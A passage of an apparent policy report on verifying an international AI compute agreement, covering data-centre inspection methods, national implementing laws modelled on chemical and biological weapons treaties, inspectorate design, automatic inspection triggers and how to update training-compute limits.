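The inspectors receive four results from the trusted cluster, but see no code or weights. The files matched their fingerprints, the repeated segments agreed and the model passed its test, but some computing is unaccounted for. The inspectors ask the developer to explain the extra computing, which may have an innocent cause such as testing repaired chips.

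Four yes-or-no answers can't reveal a model's weights, which take trillions of digits to write down, but they could reveal a specific fact, such as whether the developer trained on a particular set of data. The developer will therefore want to read the questions first, while the inspectors will want to keep some questions secret so that nobody can train a model to pass them. One compromise is to let the developer inspect the program that runs the tests, and to limit how much the program can output. The limit should cover all inspections together, because information from separate answers accumulates, as the hosts found in Norway.

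Repeating segments also has weaknesses. Two honest runs can differ slightly, so inspectors have to allow some tolerance, which a cheat may be able to exploit. Baker and colleagues also warn that a developer might fabricate records of computing it never did. Researchers have proposed further tests to catch this, but the tests still need work.

### How much of this is ready?

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle do the whole job:

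| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of what they run | Existing features are probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | Separate devices record data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare measurements with declared use, and repeat samples of the work | Measurements are imprecise |
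| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | States use their own spies and intercepts | Other states can't easily check the findings |

They think that states would need little preparation to start the three layers that rely on people, but that a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The layers also support one another, since staff who help a government tamper with meters or chips might report it. This protection will weaken if AI takes over more of the work and fewer people need to know about the tampering.

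Harack and colleagues judge that states can't verify rules on data centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort, and perhaps sooner. They describe two ways to do this. One uses "confidential computing", a security feature already in some leading AI chips that lets people run agreed programs on data they can't see. The other uses new devices on network cables to make fingerprints of all the data that passes through. They suggest that devices outside the chip might take only months to design and install, but say the cost and difficulty of doing this at scale are unknown.

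The two studies disagree about existing chips. Harack and colleagues see a chance to introduce confidential computing quickly. But Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions would withstand a capable attacker, and note that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security features. Their caution seems right for an agreement between rival governments, which have far more resources than most hackers. An early agreement would do better to rely on sensors, repeated samples and people, and to add chip features as they improve.

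Such an agreement would catch only large violations. If power measurements were accurate to within 5 per cent, a site with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 5,000. After another year of better algorithms, those 5,000 chips could be enough to match a run at today's cap. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for activities that use thousands of chips over several months, and they expect the less precise methods to suit the early years of an agreement best.

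### Is verification research a substitute for disarmament?

Plant's study of Britain's programme raises the possibility that a government can study how to verify disarmament in order to put disarmament off. Britain has cut its arsenal, but nobody verified the cuts, and when Plant wrote, the nuclear test ban was the only nuclear arms control agreement it had joined. The research helped Labour leaders reassure party members who opposed nuclear weapons. It cost an estimated £2–3 million a year, less than 0.1 per cent of spending on the weapons. Plant doesn't think the motives were purely cynical, gives the programme a "mixed scorecard", and credits it with making it normal for states without nuclear weapons to take part.

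AI companies could use verification research in the same way. According to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, in the newsletter amodo, leading figures from all the major developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. They give up little by asking, and they can go on building while the research continues. A developer would show more commitment by letting outsiders run a trial inspection at a working data centre. Plant wants Britain to plan for inspections when it designs new warhead facilities, and companies could do the same for the data centres they are building now.

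The best argument for starting early is that the technical work takes years, while a political opening may be short. But being ready doesn't guarantee an agreement. The Trilateral Initiative had solved most of its technical problems by 2001, and Russia and the United States were close to agreeing on a model text, but then new leaders in both countries lost interest. Even the number of inspections can be a political question. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three a year under a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). The treaty they signed that summer left out underground tests, which the inspections were meant to check.

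In *Trust, but P(verify)*, nuclear specialists Panda and McKeon (2026) accept that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political and expect the same for AI. They still recommend preparing the technical work now, even if an agreement seems unlikely, and propose an expert exchange on verification. They think nuclear experience can help AI researchers turn technical ideas into diplomatic agreements and lasting institutions.

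Arms control and AI specialists already have some contact. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) came out of a two-day event in April 2026, where about 60 arms control professionals, researchers and students looked for lessons for AI in arms control data. *Two Black Boxes* (Murphy) describes a week that nuclear policy specialists spent in the San Francisco Bay Area to learn about AI. An exchange between the two fields would add most if it included exercises like the ones in Norway as well as discussion. Engineers from an AI company could play the inspectors while arms controllers ran the data centre. A freely available model could stand in for the secret one, as cobalt did for plutonium. In a later round, the hosts should be as unhelpful as the British were in 2010, because rival governments may well be that unhelpful in a real inspection.

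## What national laws, inspectorate and scientific review would an AI agreement need?

An AI agreement would bind governments, but companies own most of the advanced chips and train most of the models. A treaty alone usually gives inspectors no right to enter a company's building, so each government has to create that right in its own law. Since 2008, VERTIC has run a programme that helps states write such laws for chemical and biological weapons.

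### Laws that reach companies

When the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), Congress passed a law that lets the government make chemical companies submit declarations and admit inspectors. According to the US Department of Commerce's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, officials can obtain warrants, so a company can't keep inspectors out by refusing. The US Congress' *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* (1998) also protects confidential information and penalises companies that fail to keep records. But it lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, an exception the treaty doesn't contain. Governments negotiating over data centres would need to read each other's laws as well as the treaty, because a similar exception could cover the most important sites.

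Many CWC members don't have a complete law. VERTIC (2023) told a conference of the treaty's members that 122 of the 193 had reported comprehensive legislation by July 2022, 25 years after the treaty took effect. Another 36 had reported partial laws and 35 none. These figures had barely changed since 2018. Similar gaps might matter less for AI at first, since a few countries hold most of the chips. But chips are easy to ship, and a developer who wanted to avoid inspectors would look for a country without such a law.

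VERTIC starts by surveying the laws a country already has. Its lawyers have broken the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and related obligations into 137 legal measures, and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) into 163. As VERTIC's *Legislative Analysis Tools* explains, the survey lists the measures in one column and the country's existing provisions in another, so empty cells show which measures the country's laws lack. VERTIC kept the method in-house until 2021, then published the templates for officials to use themselves.

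Governments can also ask VERTIC to help draft a bill. *VERTIC's National Implementing Measures Programme* (Spence, 2009) describes a free service in which lawyers work with officials on a first draft and comment on later ones until the bill passes. Drafting involves a large part of the government. Botswana's public prosecutors, attorney general's staff and officials from the defence, agriculture and communications ministries attended an online drafting workshop held by VERTIC (2022). A workshop on AI would need the energy and trade ministries too.

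VERTIC can only help governments that want a law, but pressure from the UN Security Council may persuade some of the others. The Council's Resolution 1540 of 2004 ordered every state to adopt laws that keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other private groups. De Vries (2023), in *Recent Developments in the National Implementation of Biological Weapons Convention*, found a clear increase in criminal laws on biological weapons in the years that followed. The timing doesn't prove that the resolution caused the increase, but an order from the Council probably pushes governments harder than a treaty article alone.

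States drafting a law from scratch can adapt VERTIC's model law for the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium dates the latest version to March 2023. Such a law has roughly the following parts, and an AI law could have similar ones.

| Part | Biological weapons | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Weapons by purpose, dangerous agents by list | Forbidden uses by purpose, chips and training runs by technical limits |
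| Offences | Making a weapon or preparing to | Training a forbidden model or buying chips for one |
| Licensing | Permits to hold or transfer listed agents | Permits to run large data centres or resell their chips |
| Reporting | Records of stocks, transfers and losses | Chip inventories and advance notice of large training runs |
| Right of entry | Inspectors visit laboratories and take samples | Inspectors count chips and repeat parts of a run |
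| Confidentiality | Penalties for officials who leak trade secrets | The same for model weights and code |
| Penalties | Prison and fines | Prison, fines and loss of the permit |
| National authority | An office that answers for the treaty | An office that also employs AI engineers |

The law would have to apply to a country's companies abroad, or they could train forbidden models on chips rented in another country. It should also cover preparations for training, because anyone who has trained a forbidden model can copy it in minutes. Prosecutors need to be able to act while the developer is still assembling the chips.

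National law also reaches individuals whom no international inspector would visit. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *National enforcement of proliferation and disarmament law* describes the first conviction under Britain's Biological Weapons Act, in 2014, forty years after Parliament passed the act. A court jailed a London graphic designer for three years for acquiring abrin, a deadly toxin.

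Few countries have an office that could enforce an AI law. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) describes this gap in Australia. The country's safeguards office oversees its nuclear and chemical treaty obligations, while its new AI Safety Institute has expertise in models but no mandate to verify anything, and nothing connects the two bodies. A national AI authority would need both the safeguards office's legal powers and the institute's technical knowledge.

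### The European Union's powers

The European Union already has part of such a law. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, test models, order companies to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* adds that these powers apply wherever a company has its headquarters, and that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing to provide information.

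Developers must also notify the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, a requirement close to a treaty declaration. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says the Commission prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with companies and hold its formal powers in reserve. It may have too few staff to do much else. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

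The Commission's powers would be a good start for the national part of an AI agreement. But they don't reach developers who never offer a model in the European market, and the act exempts AI used only for military or national security purposes. The Commission also acts only for the EU and has no duty to share its findings with China or the United States. An agreement between rivals would need a body that reports its findings to all of them.

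### Who would the inspectors work for?

Under most nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, each side inspects the other. The CWC created a new body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), while the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave the job to an existing one, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares how these arrangements work, and *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) gives figures for their size.

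| | US–Russian treaties | OPCW | IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Each side's own officials, such as the 30 Americans at one missile factory | About 100 international inspectors | About 3,000 verification activities a year at over 1,300 facilities |
| Task | Confirm missile and warhead limits | Check chemical plants and the destruction of weapons | Check that nuclear material stays in civilian use |
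| Reason for a visit | A yearly quota, at short notice | A routine schedule or a member's challenge | A routine schedule or an unresolved question |
| Who handles suspected violations | A joint commission, by consensus | A 41-state council | A 35-state board, which can go to the UN Security Council |

Mutual inspection depends on the two governments continuing to cooperate. Russia stopped American inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the New START treaty six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine. An international body can lose access too, as the IAEA did in North Korea, but its staff still have a mandate to monitor the country from outside.

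The Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, keeps a database of arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. Several teams used it at the April 2026 event that produced *Trust but Quantify*. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) examined 99 verification mechanisms. In treaties between two parties, the parties inspect each other in 58 of 61 cases. In treaties with more members, this falls to 53 per cent, and international bodies do the rest. This is probably mainly because large treaties have too many pairs of members for each pair to arrange its own inspections. The CWC's 193 members, for example, form 18,528 pairs.

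In *Trust but Quantify*, Miars and colleagues scored 31 agreements on six features, including depth of access, the inspectors' independence and whether visits happen automatically. Users can change the weight of each feature in the ranking, so an agreement with many mechanisms but no independent inspectors could rank high or low depending on what the user thinks matters.

The teams draw different conclusions for AI. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new international inspectorate because they think exchanges between two states will be insufficient. Chennery and colleagues would start with governments overseeing their own laboratories and build the inspectorate later. The database can't settle this disagreement because it records what treaties provide for, not how well the provisions worked. It also covers agreements between states, so it contains little about how a government might check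 its own companies.

The strongest case for an early two-state agreement is that the United States and China lead AI development. Daley sketches one in which both would declare large training runs in advance. National laws would require companies to keep tamper-evident records, and a jointly run secretariat would compare these with chip inventories and request managed access when something looked wrong. Other countries that host chips would still have to cooperate. The plan would warn each side of what the other is building without capping it, which should make it easier to accept. But a state that expected its lead in AI to last would have little reason to give its rival that warning.

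Any inspectorate will struggle to recruit inspectors because AI companies pay much more. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that OPCW and IAEA inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also loses expertise because it makes its staff leave after seven years. Paying 100 inspectors $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, which is small compared with the cost of the data centres they would visit. Governments may still find the individual salaries harder to defend than the total.

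### Inspections that nobody requests

Any member of the CWC can request a challenge inspection of another member, though none has ever done so. The state facing inspection can't refuse, and the OPCW's council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote to do so within 12 hours. Few countries could get the 31 votes needed.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame the lack of requests on politics, since accusing a country means confronting any great power that protects it. The accuser may also have to reveal how it learned of the site. If inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish and risks a challenge in return. Members have preferred less confrontational methods, such as the OPCW's fact-finding missions in Syria.

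For AI, they propose a Global AI Monitoring Network that would collect electricity data, chip export records, cloud usage patterns and voluntary data centre readings. Unusual computing activity would automatically trigger an inspection, so no state would have to accuse another. They also want parties to promise not to obstruct each other's satellites and other national means of monitoring. All ten such promises in the database come from bilateral treaties. In an AI treaty, the promise could forbid disguising a data centre's cooling equipment.

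Automatic triggers would help with the fear of making accusations, but they would also produce false alarms. A network that checked 1,000 data centres every week and wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 checks would order 52 needless inspections a year. If there were one real violation a year, more than 98 per cent of visits would find nothing. A visit would then no longer imply guilt, which might be an advantage. But the false alarms would also tempt companies to call the system harassment and governments to demand a less sensitive trigger. If the readings were voluntary, a cheat could stop sending them, so missing data would have to count as a trigger too.

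Governments would then have to agree on how sensitive the triggers should be, and arms control experience suggests that engineers can't decide this for them. In the 1963 test ban talks, seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit some of the unexplained tremors. If there had been 50 of these a year and five were secret tests, three randomly chosen visits would have had a 28 per cent chance of reaching at least one test, and seven a 55 per cent chance. No calculation shows which chance is high enough. As Daley notes, neither side's number of visits came from a technical expert. Each reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, and inspections also gave the other side a chance to spy.

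Daley argues that these problems make each other worse in AI. More access gives more assurance but exposes more secrets, while limits on access leave doubts that domestic opponents can use to demand more inspections. Better AI analysis doesn't solve this, because a program that can detect a violation in a data centre's records can also reveal more about the host's legitimate work. A host might therefore withdraw data it was willing to share a year earlier. Negotiators could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance which analyses inspectors may run, as well as which records they receive.

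### Keeping the rules up to date

The BWC has had no inspectors for half a century. The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme while it belonged to the treaty, and defectors revealed it, as Wasil and colleagues recount. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections, saying it would put "national security and confidential business information at risk" (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). AI companies and governments could make the same objection to opening their data centres.

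BWC members returned to the subject in 2022, when they set up a working group that decides by consensus. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes the group's draft plans for a body to review science and technology. A group open to all members would report every year, and a smaller committee would do much of the technical work. By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had at least informally agreed 93.5 per cent of the working group's report, but none of it is settled unless they agree on the whole. The ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding". The working group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December.

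Some of the delay comes from real disagreements, such as whether verification should be legally binding, and some comes from more mundane questions of wording. In August, delegates had to compare the treaty documents in six languages to work out whether "biannually" meant twice a year or every two years. Consensus also has benefits, since states are more likely to carry out rules they have accepted, and CBW Events credits the BWC with a major part in preventing biological weapons from spreading widely.

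Bijl, Cürük and Ding (2025) argue in *The INTENT Framework* that the treaty's intent-based definition of a weapon can adapt to new technology. The ban may therefore stay relevant even if it is reviewed infrequently. A numerical limit on AI would become outdated, since sixfold yearly gains in training efficiency would compound to nearly 8,000-fold in the five years between conferences.

The CWC separates its main text from its technical annexes, which members can change without renegotiating the treaty. A change that the council recommends is approved if no member objects within 90 days. Otherwise, it goes to a conference of all members. Even this process takes time. After the March 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, members agreed in 2019 to add that family of chemicals to the treaty's lists, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. Over that period,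 AI efficiency gains at the same rate would exceed 50-fold.

An AI agreement could make change the default. Each year the limit would fall automatically:

new limit = old limit ÷ measured gain in training efficiency

Members could stop the change by a large majority vote, but no single state could block it. The EU's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations belong in its most strictly regulated group. In a milder version of the same procedure, the Commission can change that figure unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months.

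Whoever measures the gain would have a lot of power, because a high estimate could bring hundreds of new companies under the rules. AI companies hold much of the evidence and might understate their progress, so national laws would have to make them report it. One model for the measuring body is the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, whose 25 members serve in a personal capacity and rotate, according to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute. Speakers at a UNIDIR event also recommended recording dissent in the final report instead of forcing agreement. An AI treaty could limit any automatic change to tenfold in a year, require the experts to publish their reasoning, and leave the ban itself and the penalties to governments. It should also penalise experts who hide conflicts of interest, a question the BWC talks left open in August.

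The experts could start work before there is a treaty. VERTIC's July 2025 bulletin covered a proposal for a UN group of scientific and technical experts on verifying nuclear disarmament, although no disarmament treaty of that kind exists. A similar group began work on seismic monitoring in 1976, twenty years before states signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. An AI group could begin by agreeing on how to measure training efficiency.

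Negotiators could also try to avoid the need for consensus. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* describes a possible model in which states would opt in to the measures they support. The test ban shows the limits of avoiding consensus. In 1996, when one state could block the text, Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it. But the treaty is still not in force, because every country on a list that includes the United States and China must ratify it. An AI agreement could begin without every country, but it would need the United States and China.

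Automatic changes would also have to take effect in each member's national law. VERTIC reminded CWC members in 2023 that their laws needed to reflect the chemicals added in 2020. An AI law could avoid the need for such amendments by referring to the treaty's current limit instead of copying the number. Some parliaments would resist letting an outside body change what counts as an offence, so the law could give them a few months to object. Companies would need a similar period to declare chips and apply for permits before anyone could prosecute them under the new limit.
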